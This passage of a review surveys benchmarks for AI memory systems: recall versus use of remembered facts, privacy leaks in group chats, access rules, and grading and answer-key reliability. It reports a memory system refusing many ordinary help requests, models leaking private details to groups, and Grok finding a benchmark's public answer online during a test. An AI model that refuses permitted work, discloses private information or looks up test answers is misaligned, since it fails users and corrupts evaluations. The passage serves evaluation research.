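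| Method | Recall, all | Use, all | Use, single | Use, distributed | Use, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.669 | 0.469 | 0.510 | 0.478 | 0.374 |
| Full context, GPT-5.6-terra | 0.570 | 0.431 | 0.505 | 0.435 | 0.303 |
| Full context, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.628 | 0.428 | 0.473 | 0.426 | 0.371 |
| Full context, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.494 | 0.348 | 0.446 | 0.343 | 0.226 |
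| BM25 | 0.539 | 0.370 | 0.446 | 0.376 | 0.230 |
| Dense retrieval | 0.529 | 0.362 | 0.428 | 0.368 | 0.242 |
| MemoryOS | 0.513 | 0.269 | 0.380 | 0.255 | 0.168 |
| EverMemOS | 0.621 | 0.247 | 0.137 | 0.284 | 0.253 |
| Mem0 | 0.370 | 0.245 | 0.305 | 0.241 | 0.172 |
| xMemory | 0.546 | 0.203 | 0.133 | 0.223 | 0.220 |
| LightMem | 0.227 | 0.139 | 0.192 | 0.131 | 0.094 |

EverMemOS, which stores a conversation as a series of episodes, had the best recall of the memory systems. It scored 0.621 on recall, compared with 0.570 for the same model given the full conversation, but it scored only 0.247 on use, compared with 0.431. The recall and use scores count different things, so the change in ranking is more informative than the drop in score. EverMemOS fell from third on recall to tenth on use, while BM25 rose from sixth to fourth.

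EverMemOS's lead on recall also depends on scoring that ignores extra facts in an answer. A second measure, F1, lowers the score when an answer includes facts the question didn't ask for. On F1, GPT-5.6-terra with full context beat EverMemOS on all three types of recall item. EverMemOS seems to recover more of the right facts partly by returning more facts overall.

Refusals may explain much of EverMemOS's poor score for using remembered details. It declined 25 of 60 sampled requests for help. If that rate held throughout and refusals scored zero, its other replies would average roughly 0.4, close to the score with full context. This estimate is rough because EverMemOS may refuse the harder requests. But it suggests that a system whose notes work well for direct questions may refuse to answer when the user doesn't say which facts are needed.

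With full context, GPT-5.6-terra's use score was 0.505 on items with a single memory and 0.303 on items with conflicting memories. Old values left in the history are one likely cause of the gap, but the requests and rubrics also differ between the two types. Conflicting items carry a penalty for using the outdated value, and annotators found more faults in their rubrics than in those for other items.

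### How a remembered fact goes unused

Because the recall and use items are different, a gap between the scores doesn't show that a system failed to use something it could recall. Hu and colleagues therefore found 497 facts that were each tested directly by a recall question and also needed for a request in the same group. They checked whether each system recalled the fact for the question and used it for the request.

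The memory systems recalled but didn't use 21% to 27% of the 497 facts, compared with 11% to 16% for the full-context models. EverMemOS recalled 66% of the facts and used 65% of those, while the full-context models used 73% to 85% of the facts they recalled.

Memory systems sometimes recalled a fact for the question but left it out of their reply to the request. In 36% of these cases, the fact never reached the answer model when it handled the request. In the other 64%, the model received the fact but didn't apply it. The judge sometimes overlooks paraphrased facts, and correcting for this would reduce the second group by about a seventh, but it would still be the larger group.

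Missing evidence accounts for 74% of LightMem's unused facts but only 14% of EverMemOS's. Better search could therefore help LightMem a great deal, while EverMemOS mostly needs to make better use of the evidence it retrieves.

Both failures depend on how the request is worded. Four of the six memory systems found at least 84% of the missing facts when a question named them directly. The question "What is Leila allergic to?" shares words with Jonas's message, unlike the request "Suggest three starters." Even when the model received a fact, it used that fact less often if the request was worded differently.

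Members' real requests were harder than those generated for the benchmark. When the model had been given the fact, it used it for 30% of real requests and 51% of generated ones with memory systems, and for 58% and 71% with full context. Both kinds of request shared about as many words with the facts, so shared vocabulary doesn't explain the gap. Hu and colleagues suggest that generated requests are usually about the same subject as the fact, whereas people just ask for what they want. If so, benchmarks that use only generated requests probably overestimate how often an assistant will use the facts it has been given.

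### Two repairs

Hu and colleagues tried one repair for each failure. Before the model answers, Relational Evidence Refinement groups search results about the same people, events or decisions, marks updates and conflicts, and looks for missing supporting items. Assistance Constraint Binding turns the retrieved facts into conditions that the reply has to meet. For each condition, it records whom the fact concerns, when it applies, whether it is still current and an exact supporting quotation. Software then checks the quotation. In the dinner chat, a condition might be "Leila: no peanuts, applies to shared dishes, still current", with Jonas's message as the source.

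| System | Use score, original | With evidence refinement | With constraint binding | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EverMemOS | 0.247 | 0.265 | 0.279 | About 0.291 |
| xMemory | 0.203 | 0.225 | 0.242 | About 0.249 |
| LightMem | 0.139 | 0.202 | 0.163 | About 0.209 |

As the earlier analysis predicted, LightMem, which usually lacked the facts, gained most from evidence refinement, while the other two systems gained most from constraint binding. The gains were modest, and even with both repairs, all three systems scored well below plain BM25's 0.370.

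The explanation that evidence refinement helps by recovering facts the search missed is also incomplete. xMemory and EverMemOS both improved with refinement, even though the share of necessary messages reaching the model hardly changed for xMemory and fell by 10 to 12 points for EverMemOS. The benefit for these two systems must come from how refinement arranges the evidence or from what it removes. Recovering missed facts remains a plausible explanation for LightMem, for which the researchers couldn't measure this share.

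### Answering as a particular colleague would

Some requests depend more on a person's habits than on any one fact. EverMemBench, the office benchmark from a different team whose leader is also named Hu, includes multiple-choice questions about three kinds of habit. The dataset summary in *EGCForest* (2026) lists 176 questions about style, 169 about skill and 196 about role.

A style question might ask for a project update as written by someone who uses terse, jargon-filled bullet points, with formal paragraphs among the wrong options. A skill question asks what a given person would suggest. If a service is slow, a Java developer should suggest Java tools, even if a Python tool would be a sensible general recommendation. A role question might ask for a report on a service failure, in which a product manager would describe the effect on users and an engineer would describe the memory leak.

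The table shows the percentage of correct answers that Hu and colleagues report for some of the set-ups.

| Answer model and method | Style | Skill | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, full context | 67.1 | 53.3 | 68.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, MemOS | 38.6 | 62.7 | 71.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Mem0 | 36.9 | 56.2 | 61.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, full context | 39.2 | 35.5 | 38.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, MemOS | 29.0 | 32.5 | 48.5 |
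| GPT-4.1-mini, MemoBase | 17.1 | 29.6 | 38.8 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 5 to 8 points. Gemini lost 28 points on style when it used MemOS instead of the full history, but it did as well or slightly better on skill and role. Hu and colleagues explain that style is a pattern across many messages, which a search for a few relevant ones can't recover. A single message may be enough to show a skill, such as programming in Java.

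Missing facts may also contribute to the drop. The wrong options vary in both style and facts, so a system that recognises how someone writes can still choose an update with the wrong content. Style is still difficult for newer systems. *RippleMem* (2026) describes a memory system that did best on seven of EverMemBench's nine question types, all except style and skill.

### Using a memory without being asked

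People often expect an assistant to take the past into account without being asked. Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Remember*, built MemReal-Bench to test this with fictional characters who talk to users alone and in groups. They derived the personalities and relationships from a month of real conversations, then used these to generate new dialogues. The benchmark has 511 direct questions about the past and 310 situations in which a good reply should reflect it.

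In one of the paper's examples, a user once preferred to be alone when upset but has recently been preparing for an interview with the character's help. When the user says they feel low today, a search for similar messages finds the old preference, and the character withdraws. A better reply gently asks about the interview. Unlike GroupAssistBench, MemReal-Bench also accepts replies that use a memory without mentioning it, such as when a character keeps the distance a user once requested.

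Jia and colleagues gave the answer model exactly the right memories. It answered 96.67% of direct questions correctly but used the memory appropriately in only 50.65% of situations. When the reply had to reflect the user's preferences, it succeeded in 7 of 35 cases.

Comparing these two averages somewhat overstates the gap, because the direct questions cover only 176 of the 310 situations. In those 176, the model could almost always state the fact when asked but used it in only 55.7% of them, which is still a large gap of 41 points.

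The researchers' own system, MindMem, succeeded in 59.0% of the situations, more than the model did when given only the correct memories. A-Mem, the best of the other systems, managed 34.8%. Before MindMem replies, a small trained model infers what the user may need, chooses memories and passes its reasoning to the answer model. When Jia and colleagues removed this step and the evidence it finds, the score fell to 29.7%. The reasoning and extra evidence together improve the score, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

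Jia and colleagues also examined 100 of MindMem's 127 failures. In 36, the memory never reached the answer model, and in 64 it did but the reply didn't reflect it. These percentages match those from GroupAssistBench only by coincidence, since the researchers deliberately chose failures of different kinds and studied a single system.

### When memory makes a reply worse

A system can also rely on memory too much. *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven memory systems on 2,500 real conversations, each between one person and a chatbot. One measure, persona awareness, is the share of replies that correctly apply something the user has revealed, such as their education. Another rates how emotionally appropriate a reply is, from 1 to 5. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the replies for every system.

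EverMemOS raised persona awareness from 0.41 to 0.72 but lowered the emotional rating for English from 2.79 to 2.68. Hu and colleagues cite this result as evidence that recalling a fact differs from using it well. However, the other six systems showed no such trade-off. They lowered both scores, with persona awareness falling to between 0.25 and 0.39 and the emotional rating to between 1.79 and 2.23.

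Xiao and colleagues attribute the losses to "personalization bias", in which a model relies too heavily on the memories it receives. All seven systems also made the model worse at separating facts about the user from fiction. For example, if a middle-aged professional once role-played as a student, the model shouldn't put the student's details in the professional's CV. But when the researchers gave the model the correct memories, its emotional rating rose to 3.21. Remembering someone's past doesn't always make a reply less sensitive, so the harm probably comes from what the systems store and retrieve.

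Calling earlier messages "memories" can make a model more likely to mention them. In *RealCompanion*, Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied ten people's conversations with an AI companion, 27,218 messages in all. In a random sample of the users' messages, only 3.4% depended on anything outside the current thread, though ten people are too few to establish how often the past matters in general. When the researchers labelled the same old messages "memories" instead of "earlier messages", models brought up the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often, even when the reply didn't need it. A test in which every question needs the history can't detect when models bring up the past unnecessarily.

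### The right detail before the wrong audience

In a group chat, an unnecessary detail can do more harm because everybody sees it. Suppose Leila has told the assistant privately that she is pregnant and avoiding raw fish. If Marta asks the group whether to choose sushi or Thai food, the assistant can recommend Thai food, but it shouldn't give the reason.

In *MuPPET*, Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues (2026) tested this in 562 generated workplace chats. They formed 11 teams of 20 people and chose one employee in each for the assistant to represent. The assistant's memories contain something private about that employee, such as a health condition, as well as preferences and constraints it can use. A colleague then asks a legitimate question about scheduling, travel or workload. If the employee has a chronic illness, a good reply might turn down an extra shift without mentioning the illness.

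A model judge decides whether the reply states or strongly implies the private information. A separate judge counts the reply as useful if it reflects at least one relevant preference or constraint. This standard is lenient because a reply that uses one constraint and misses three still passes.

To measure the effect of the audience, Ruzzetti and colleagues gave each model the same memories and conversation under two conditions. In one, only the person who asked would see the reply, and in the other the whole group would. Both conditions included a note about whom the employee didn't want to tell. The table gives the percentage of replies that leaked private information.

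| Model | One-to-one | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 53.1 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.6 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.0 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.9 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.2 | 26.7 |

Six of the seven models leaked more in the group, and the rates for Gemini and GPT-5.5 roughly doubled. The instructions differed slightly, which may account for part of the increase. In the one-to-one condition, the note was an instruction not to discuss the matter with the current recipient. In the group, it listed the people who shouldn't find out, so the model had to check the list against those present. Models face this difficulty in real group chats too, but a plain instruction not to tell the group might have prevented more leaks.

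Without a note about the employee's wishes, Gemini leaked private information in 39.1% of replies and GPT-5.5 in 49.0%. Ruzzetti and colleagues tested two defences in this setting. One adds strict privacy instructions to the prompt, and the other, PrivacyChecker, has the model work through the privacy decision in explicit steps. The table gives percentages of all replies.

| Model | Leaks, no defence | Leaks, strict prompt | Leaks, PrivacyChecker | Useful, no defence | Useful, strict prompt | Useful, PrivacyChecker |
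|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.0 | 9.3 | 12.9 | 82.0 | 65.8 | 71.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.1 | 9.2 | 17.9 | 74.9 | 65.8 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 64.5 | 51.4 | 31.1 | 81.1 | 77.4 | 74.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.3 | 54.4 | 22.2 | 67.3 | 63.7 | 50.4 |

The strict prompt worked best for the two stronger models, but with it GPT-5.5 gave a useful reply 16 points less often. The smaller models benefited more from PrivacyChecker, though they still leaked in at least a fifth of their replies. This matters for organisations that run a small model on their own computers to protect sensitive data, because the assistant can still leak that data to a colleague.

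The researchers also gave the models simpler tasks, such as identifying who was in the conversation and judging whether the group should hear the private information. The Llama models often failed to keep track of the participants. The stronger models more often misjudged what was suitable for the whole group, or passed every simple task and leaked the information anyway. Passing those tasks suggests that a model can recognise what should stay private, but doesn't show that it applies that judgement when writing a reply.

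MuPPET counts any disclosure of the private information as a leak, although some employees might not mind. It also covers only generated workplace conversations in English. Its scoring would suit Leila's pregnancy better than her peanut allergy, which the whole group already knows about and the restaurant needs to know about. GroupAssistBench rewards replies that state such shared facts. An assistant trained to do well on only one benchmark could learn habits that lower its score on the other.

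### Rules about who may ask

Some shared assistants have explicit rules about access. At a clinic, a relative may be allowed to know the time of an appointment but not the test results. *GateMem* (2026) tests whether assistants follow such rules in medical, office, education and household settings. It has 2,218 test points across 91 generated conversations, which average about 13 people each. At each test point, the system receives the asker's identity and the relevant access rules.

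The test measures three things. Utility, U, is the share of legitimate requests that the system answers correctly and completely. A is the share of restricted requests where it reveals protected information or fails to refuse or redact. F is the share of tests after a deletion request where it reveals or confirms the deleted information, or fails to reply that it has no such memory. The overall score is

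U · (1 − A) · (1 − F)

For example, a system that answers 90% of legitimate requests correctly, fails on 20% of restricted ones and fails 30% of the deletion tests scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504. A system that refuses everybody scores zero, because it has no utility. However, systems with the same score can differ in ways that would matter a lot to a hospital. A system that never leaks but answers only half the legitimate requests scores 0.5, and so does one that answers them all but fails on half the restricted ones.

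No method tested in *GateMem* did well on all three measures. Giving the model the full history often produced the best overall score but used many tokens. Retrieval and memory systems could use fewer, but they still revealed restricted or deleted information. The deletion tests check only the assistant's replies, so a system could pass them all while keeping the deleted information in its database.

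## How answers are graded and how far the scores can be trusted

When Owen asks the assistant which day the dinner is on, a grader has to decide whether "Sunday", "the 15th" and "Sunday, I think" each count as correct. A benchmark score adds up hundreds of these decisions, so it depends on the grading method, the answer key and the answer model as well as the memory system.

### What each grading method misses

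With exact match, a program accepts a reply only if it is identical to the reference answer. This costs almost nothing to run and always gives the same verdict on the same reply, but it rejects correct answers that are written differently. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a grader that accepts only "4" and marks "$4.00" wrong.

Bugs in the matching code can distort scores more. AutoMem, which makes a memory system, first scored its system at 22.2% on questions about time. Its grading program had failed to match dates that were in the answers, and fixing it raised the score to 92.06%. The same program gave 100% on a group of LoCoMo questions that have no reference answers, because it checked whether each reply contained an empty string, which is true of any text.

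A more forgiving method, token F1, gives credit for shared words. If P is the share of the reply's words that are in the reference answer, and R is the share of the reference answer's words that are in the reply, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the reference answer is "Sunday 15 March", the wrong reply "Saturday 15 March" scores 0.67 and the correct reply "Sunday" scores 0.5. The wording of replies can also affect comparisons between systems. When Chanhnourack tried a fuller search package on 1,540 LoCoMo questions, it seemed to add 2.0 points in one run and 0.7 in another. Both gains disappeared when the program scored only the final answer line of each reply.

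Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade, but a system can answer them correctly by guessing. In SocialMemBench, Owolabi's benchmark of social groups, 215 of the 1,031 questions are multiple choice. They supply about 63% of the points earned by Cognee, the weakest memory system, compared with 38% of the points earned when the model is given the full conversation. On the open-ended questions, the four existing memory systems average between 0.06 and 0.09, while searching the original messages scores 0.26. The best of the four scores about half as high as the search on the whole benchmark, but about a third as high on the open-ended questions.

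A model judge can accept an answer in any wording, but it needs rules for answers that are partly right. Owolabi's judge gives at most 0.3 to an answer that attributes a fact to the wrong person, and zero to a refusal. It must also score short correct answers as highly as long ones. Owolabi added this rule after early versions of the judge gave short correct answers lower scores.

GroupAssistBench grades replies to requests for help with weighted rubrics, which divide the judgement into smaller decisions. These rubrics can reward a partly useful reply and penalise a specific mistake, but somebody has to choose the weights. Hu and colleagues say their penalty weights reflect how common each kind of complaint was. Yet a reply loses 2 points for distorting a fact, the most common complaint, and 3 for misreading someone's current situation, which was slightly less common.

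### How often judges agree with people

| Benchmark | What the judge decides | Sample | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval | Whether an answer is right | – | Over 97% |
| GroupMemBench | Whether an answer is right | 100 answers | 99% |
| GroupAssistBench | Whether a reply meets one criterion | 1,152 decisions | 89.3% |
| SocialMemBench | Whether an open-ended answer is right | 50 answers | 84% |

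The judges can't be ranked by these percentages, because some of the decisions are harder than others. On GroupAssistBench, the human annotators agreed with each other only 89.8% of the time, and the judge agreed with their majority verdict about as often.

Despite that similarity, the GroupAssistBench judge was biased toward low scores. It credited only 67% of the remembered facts that most annotators credited, usually missing the others because the reply had paraphrased them. About half of the penalties it applied were rejected by most annotators. As a result, its average score was 0.13 lower than the score based on the annotators' majority verdicts, a large difference when the best system scores 0.469.

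The judge ranked the three sampled systems in the same order as every annotator. But those systems' scores on the full benchmark are far apart (0.431, 0.362 and 0.247), so the check provides little support for rankings of systems with similar scores. The bias also inflates the count of facts that models received but didn't use, perhaps by more than the seventh that Hu and colleagues estimate. In their sample, about a fifth of the facts the judge marked as missing were present according to most annotators.

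Yang and colleagues measured the 99% agreement for GroupMemBench themselves. They could see the judge's verdict as they reviewed each answer, which may have influenced their own. They disagreed with the judge on one of 100 answers, so the true agreement rate could still be about 95%. In that case, the judge had rejected a correct answer for including extra material. Yang and colleagues argue that such strictness affects all systems equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. That seems doubtful, because a system whose search returns several people's statements is more likely to include extra material in its answers.

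Owolabi's check was stricter because the annotator saw neither the judge's score nor the system's name. The 84% agreement corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. With only 50 answers checked, the true kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.43 to 0.86.

A judge can also agree with people on ordinary answers and still accept convincing wrong ones. Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) reports that a LoCoMo judge accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers.

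### Grading the same answers twice

Most published scores come from a single run, so they don't show how much a second run would differ. Chanhnourack measured this in an audit of LongMemEval, using a search system built by Chanhnourack. With Claude Opus writing the answers and GPT-4o judging them, the system got 479 of the 500 questions right in one run and 475 in the next. Eight questions switched between right and wrong.

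Some of that variation comes from the judge. When GPT-4o regraded the same answers from the 479-point run, it reversed three verdicts and the total became 478. Every grading run included known right and wrong answers as controls, and the judge had to classify at least 90% of them correctly. These controls would detect a broken judge, but they don't show how the judge grades borderline answers.

Changing the judge can even reverse a ranking. Chanhnourack had two judges grade the same answers from two models.

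| Answer model | Right according to GPT-4o | Right according to Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 479 | 469 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 474 | 471 |

The reversal comes from the 30 abstention questions, where GPT-4o accepted 27 of Opus's answers and Sonnet accepted 20. For example, an assistant asked what Owen is allergic to might reply that nobody has mentioned Owen having an allergy, but that Leila is allergic to peanuts. A lenient judge will accept the correction, while a strict one may object that the assistant also answered a different question. Another judge, GLM-5.3, rejected three of Opus's answers that followed this pattern.

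The choice of answer model affects scores much more than the choice of judge. With the same retrieved material, Nemotron scored 93, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 436, Kimi K3 465, GLM-5.3 471, Grok 4.6 476 and Opus 479. Even without Nemotron, the range is 43 questions, about twice the 20 that the full search package added in Chanhnourack's comparison with GPT-6.1 Sol. The models had different tools and background instructions, so the differences aren't due only to the models.

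A company can raise its memory system's score by using a better answer model. In *Memanto*, Abtahi, Rahnema and colleagues (2026) report that their company's system scored 89.8% on LongMemEval and 87.1% on LoCoMo. They tuned the search, the prompt and the choice of answer model on the same benchmarks. They note that scores increasingly reflect how well the underlying model reasons rather than how good the memory is.

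The audit includes an example of a failed improvement. Chanhnourack added a step in which a model checked each draft answer against the evidence and revised it if necessary. The step corrected 3 of 12 wrong answers but changed 11 of 58 right answers to wrong. At that rate, it would spoil about 90 of the roughly 475 right answers in a full run, and it could fix at most about 25 wrong ones.

Small control groups can miss such damage. Giving Grok more reasoning effort and access to tools spoiled none of 60 control answers, but in the full run its score fell by 15 questions. Chanhnourack estimates that the change spoiled about 3.4% of right answers, so the chance of seeing no damage in 60 was

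(1 − 0.034)⁶⁰ ≈ 0.13

Assistants with access to tools can also cheat, because LongMemEval's answers are public. In one case, Grok searched the web and found a discussion that quoted the expected answer.

### Leads that are too small or not comparable

Chronos, another memory system, has a published score of 478, between the scores of Chanhnourack's two runs. A one-question difference can't establish which system is better when regrading the same answers changes three verdicts.

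A small lead can easily be due to chance. In the first runs with Opus and Grok, 13 questions were answered correctly only with Opus and 10 only with Grok. If the two models were equally good, each of those 23 questions would be as likely to favour one as the other. A difference significant at the usual 5% level would require one model to win at least 17 of the 23, a lead of 11. Penfield's *Proposal* found that, in 56% of comparisons between systems within a LoCoMo question category, the difference was indistinguishable from noise.

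Some published scores also measure different things. Chanhnourack traced several LongMemEval results back to the number of right answers.

| System | Published result | Right answers out of 500 | Problem for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos | 95.6% | 478 | May use a different release of the data |
| Mastra | 94.87% | 468 | Averages the question types |
| OMEGA | 95.4% | 466 | Averages the question types, different judge |
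| agentmemory V4 | 481 of 500 | 481 | Its input contains only the evidence sessions |

An average over question types gives each type the same weight, however many questions it has. LongMemEval has 30 preference questions and 133 that combine sessions, counting the related abstention questions. One more right answer on a preference question raises the average by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points for a question that combines sessions. Because the questions that combine sessions are the hardest, averaging over types tends to raise the score. Chanhnourack's first run would score 97.1% instead of 95.8%.

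The agentmemory result is the highest in the table, but its input averaged only 1.9 sessions per question, compared with about 40 to 60 in the normal test, so it is a result for the oracle condition. Companies may also publish the share of evidence their search finds instead of the share of questions their system answers correctly. Vectorize's *MemPalace Benchmarks Debunked* warns that the search figure is higher, so the two shouldn't appear in the same ranking.

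### How refusals raise an average

GroupMemBench's overall score combines 606 answerable questions with 109 abstention questions. The accuracy on answerable questions is

(all right answers − right abstentions) / (715 − 109)

For Mem0, this is (184 − 90) / 606 = 94 / 606, or 15.5%.

| Method | All right answers (715) | Right abstentions (109) | Other right answers (606) | Overall score | Score without abstention |
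|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 184 | 90 | 94 | 25.7% | 15.5% |
| A-Mem | 251 | 74 | 177 | 35.1% | 29.2% |
| BM25 | 309 | 85 | 224 | 43.2% | 37.0% |
| Hindsight | 329 | 84 | 245 | 46.0% | 40.4% |

The systems rank in the same order when only the questions that have an answer are counted, but Hindsight's score is then 2.6 times Mem0's, compared with 1.8 times overall. Almost half of Mem0's right answers are refusals.

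Leaving out the abstention questions would create the opposite problem, because a system that always invents an answer would not be penalized. Publishing the two scores separately avoids both problems.

### Mistakes in the answer key

LoCoMo is one of the most widely used memory benchmarks, and Penfield Labs found mistakes in 99 of its 1,540 reference answers, or 6.4%. The mistakes include facts that don't appear in the conversations. If the judge followed the reference answers exactly, a system that answered every question correctly would score 93.6%. Differences of a few points between high scores on LoCoMo may therefore depend on which systems match the mistakes.

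Companies also disagree about what LoCoMo measures. Zep, which sells a competing memory system, objects to Mem0's use of it. Zep argues that the benchmark doesn't test memory hard enough, because in Mem0's own results a model that read the whole conversation scored about 73%, while Mem0's best version scored about 68%. Zep also points out that LoCoMo has no questions about facts that change, and that both companies had to leave out the category without reference answers.

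In its guide to benchmarks, Mem0 distinguishes memory tests, which make a system store information and find it later, from long-context tests, which give the model everything at once. By this definition, LoCoMo can still test memory if the system has to answer from its notes. The five-point gap then gives a rough idea of how much Mem0's notes and search lost. But Zep is right that a buyer with conversations this short might not need a memory system.

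Penfield Labs makes a similar objection to the shorter version of LongMemEval, whose histories fit in the context windows of current models. Earlier results showed that some models still do badly when they read those histories in full, so the test isn't trivial. But the objection has become stronger as models have improved.

LongMemEval's answer key also has mistakes. One reference answer gives 15 weeks as the time between two events that were 81 days apart, which is less than 12 weeks. Another question asks how much the user spent on workshops over four months. The reference answer, $720, includes a $500 workshop that the user describes as already attended, although its dates fall after the date of the question. Grok left that workshop out and was marked wrong, while Opus included it and was marked right.

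Chanhnourack checked the answer key for the 25 answerable questions that Grok got wrong at least once, and found one clear mistake and seven debatable answers. These counts don't give an error rate for the whole benchmark, because nobody checked the questions Grok got right every time, and a model's answer can match a wrong one in the key. Checking is also error-prone. Chanhnourack at first counted the workshop question as a clear mistake, believing that the $500 fee wasn't in the conversation, then found the message that mentions it.

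A system that scores 479 out of 500 has missed only 21 questions, and some of those depend on a debatable reading or an error in the answer key. So the shorter version of LongMemEval can still identify a weak system but can no longer rank the best ones. A near-perfect score also doesn't show that a system would remember as well in other conversations, especially if it was developed on the same 500 questions, as Chanhnourack's was.

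### Generated conversations and related models

In GroupMemBench, GPT-5 wrote the conversations, answered the questions and graded the answers. A model may follow text in its own style more easily or grade it more favourably. Other results suggest that this bias does not always decide the scores. On GroupAssistBench, OpenAI models prepared the questions and graded the replies, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than OpenAI's model. In the LongMemEval audit, Claude Sonnet graded Claude Opus more strictly than GPT-4o did.

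To address the concern about realism, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 rate their generated GroupMemBench chats, a month of their own real group chats, and chats generated from a single prompt. It scored them on naturalness, coherence, diversity, relevance, momentum and engagement. The GroupMemBench chats scored about as high as the real ones on most measures and well above the single-prompt chats.

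This shows that their method improves on a simple prompt, but it is weaker evidence that the chats are realistic, because GPT-5 was rating its own text and some of the measures reward qualities that real group chats often lack. For example, a chat in which every message moves the project forward would score well on momentum, but it wouldn't resemble many office chats. A stronger test would check whether memory systems make the same mistakes in real and generated conversations.

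Owolabi gives different reasons for using generated data. A benchmark needs to record who each fact is about, where it appears and what was true before somebody left the group, and real chats don't come with those labels. Generated chats also avoid exposing anyone's private messages. GroupAssistBench shows that researchers can add some of these labels to real conversations afterwards, but the project cost more than $53,000. It also found a gap between real and generated requests, which is a reason to label real conversations despite the cost.

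Another common criticism is that the answer model is too weak. Owolabi used GPT-4o-mini partly to expose faults in the memory, and also argues that most deployed memory systems run on smaller models. To check that the model wasn't the main limit, Owolabi gave it and Gemini 2.5 Flash the full conversations of ten small groups. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.644 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.719, a modest difference. But small groups were unusually easy for GPT-4o-mini, which did much worse on the full benchmark, so this check probably understates how much the model limits the scores.

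### Benchmarks from companies that sell memory

Many of the people who publish these scores also build the systems they test. Chanhnourack's search system is the core of Archivist, a memory product. The EverMemBench and EverMemOS teams share members, though EverMemOS wasn't one of the four memory systems EverMemBench compared. Some of the researchers behind GroupAssistBench also built xMemory, one of the systems they tested.

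These ties don't make the results wrong. xMemory came 13th out of 14 on GroupAssistBench's requests for help, an unlikely result if the test were designed to promote it. The greater risk is in small choices, such as how carefully somebody sets up a competitor's software. Penfield notes that each system typically comes with its own ingestion method and its own prompt for writing answers, so two scores may differ for reasons that have little to do with memory.

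Outsiders can partly check the scores if researchers publish each answer and verdict. Chanhnourack published these and the retrieved material, so anyone can recount the scores or grade the answers with another judge. But the code that finds and selects that material remains private, so nobody else can run the search on new conversations.

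## What has been measured on assistants the public uses

Nearly all the scores discussed so far come from software that researchers set up and ran themselves. When people use a finished product such as ChatGPT or Gemini, its maker controls what it stores, how it searches and which model answers.

### Model, memory system or product

Reports on AI memory often fail to distinguish between bare models, memory systems and products. A bare model, such as GPT-4o, reads whatever history the tester gives it. A memory system, such as Mem0, stores notes, and the tester can usually read them and choose the model that answers. A product, such as ChatGPT, combines a model with its maker's own memory software, instructions and settings. Outside testers can send it messages and read its replies, but they see only the parts of its memory that the company displays.

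Most benchmarks test models and memory systems. *MemUse* (2026), for example, tests the models GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and the memory systems Mem0 and Letta. The testers loaded earlier sessions straight into Letta's archive, so their results don't measure how well a Letta assistant chooses what to keep. GroupAssistBench's chats included a working assistant, but Hu and colleagues didn't score it.

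Product names can also be confusing. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of AI mental health support, labels one set-up "ChatGPT 5.4-mini with Cosmos DB", which is a model connected to a cloud database, not the ChatGPT app. This set-up made 56 recommendations over 30 simulated sessions, while one with Gemma 4-31B and a different memory made 13. The researchers don't attribute the difference to memory, because the models also differed. Comparisons of ChatGPT with Claude have the same problem, because testers can't connect Claude's model to ChatGPT's memory.

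### ChatGPT and Coze in August 2024

LongMemEval tested ChatGPT and Coze, ByteDance's platform for building chatbots, on some of its questions in the first half of August 2024. Both products offered memory only through their websites, so five annotators entered the conversations by hand.

Wu and colleagues chose 97 questions at random and gave each a history of 3 to 6 sessions, about a tenth as long as the benchmark's 115,000-token version. An annotator went through the sessions message by message, opened a new session, asked the question and judged the answer. The annotator cleared the product's memory before starting the next history.

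| Set-up | Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the whole history | GPT-4o | 91.8% |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4o-mini | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT | GPT-4o | 57.7% |
| Coze | GPT-4o | 33.0% |
| Coze | GPT-3.5-turbo | 24.7% |

GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 33.0% to 91.8%, depending on which system supplied its memory. The histories were short enough for GPT-4o to read in full, so most of the loss in accuracy must come from how the products stored the conversations and passed them to the model. Because accuracy depends so much on the memory system, a current system's score of 95% on LongMemEval can't be used to estimate how ChatGPT or Gemini would do.

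ChatGPT often altered facts while compressing its notes, whereas most of Coze's errors came from never recording the fact, especially when the user had mentioned it indirectly. Both did worst on questions that needed information from several sessions. On those, ChatGPT scored 64.7% with GPT-4o-mini and 44.1% with GPT-4o, and Coze scored at most 14.7%.

Surprisingly, ChatGPT did better with the smaller model. Each score has a margin of error of nearly 10 points, so chance may explain some of the difference. The larger model may also have rewritten its notes more freely, but the scores can't show whether it did.

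The test was also easier than the full benchmark. Wu and colleagues left out questions about what the assistant had said, because neither product remembered its own statements, and questions that depend on session dates, because the annotators couldn't spread the chats over several months. They also had no abstention questions at that stage. OpenAI has since rebuilt ChatGPT's memory twice, so its scores don't describe the current product.

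### How the products remember in 2026

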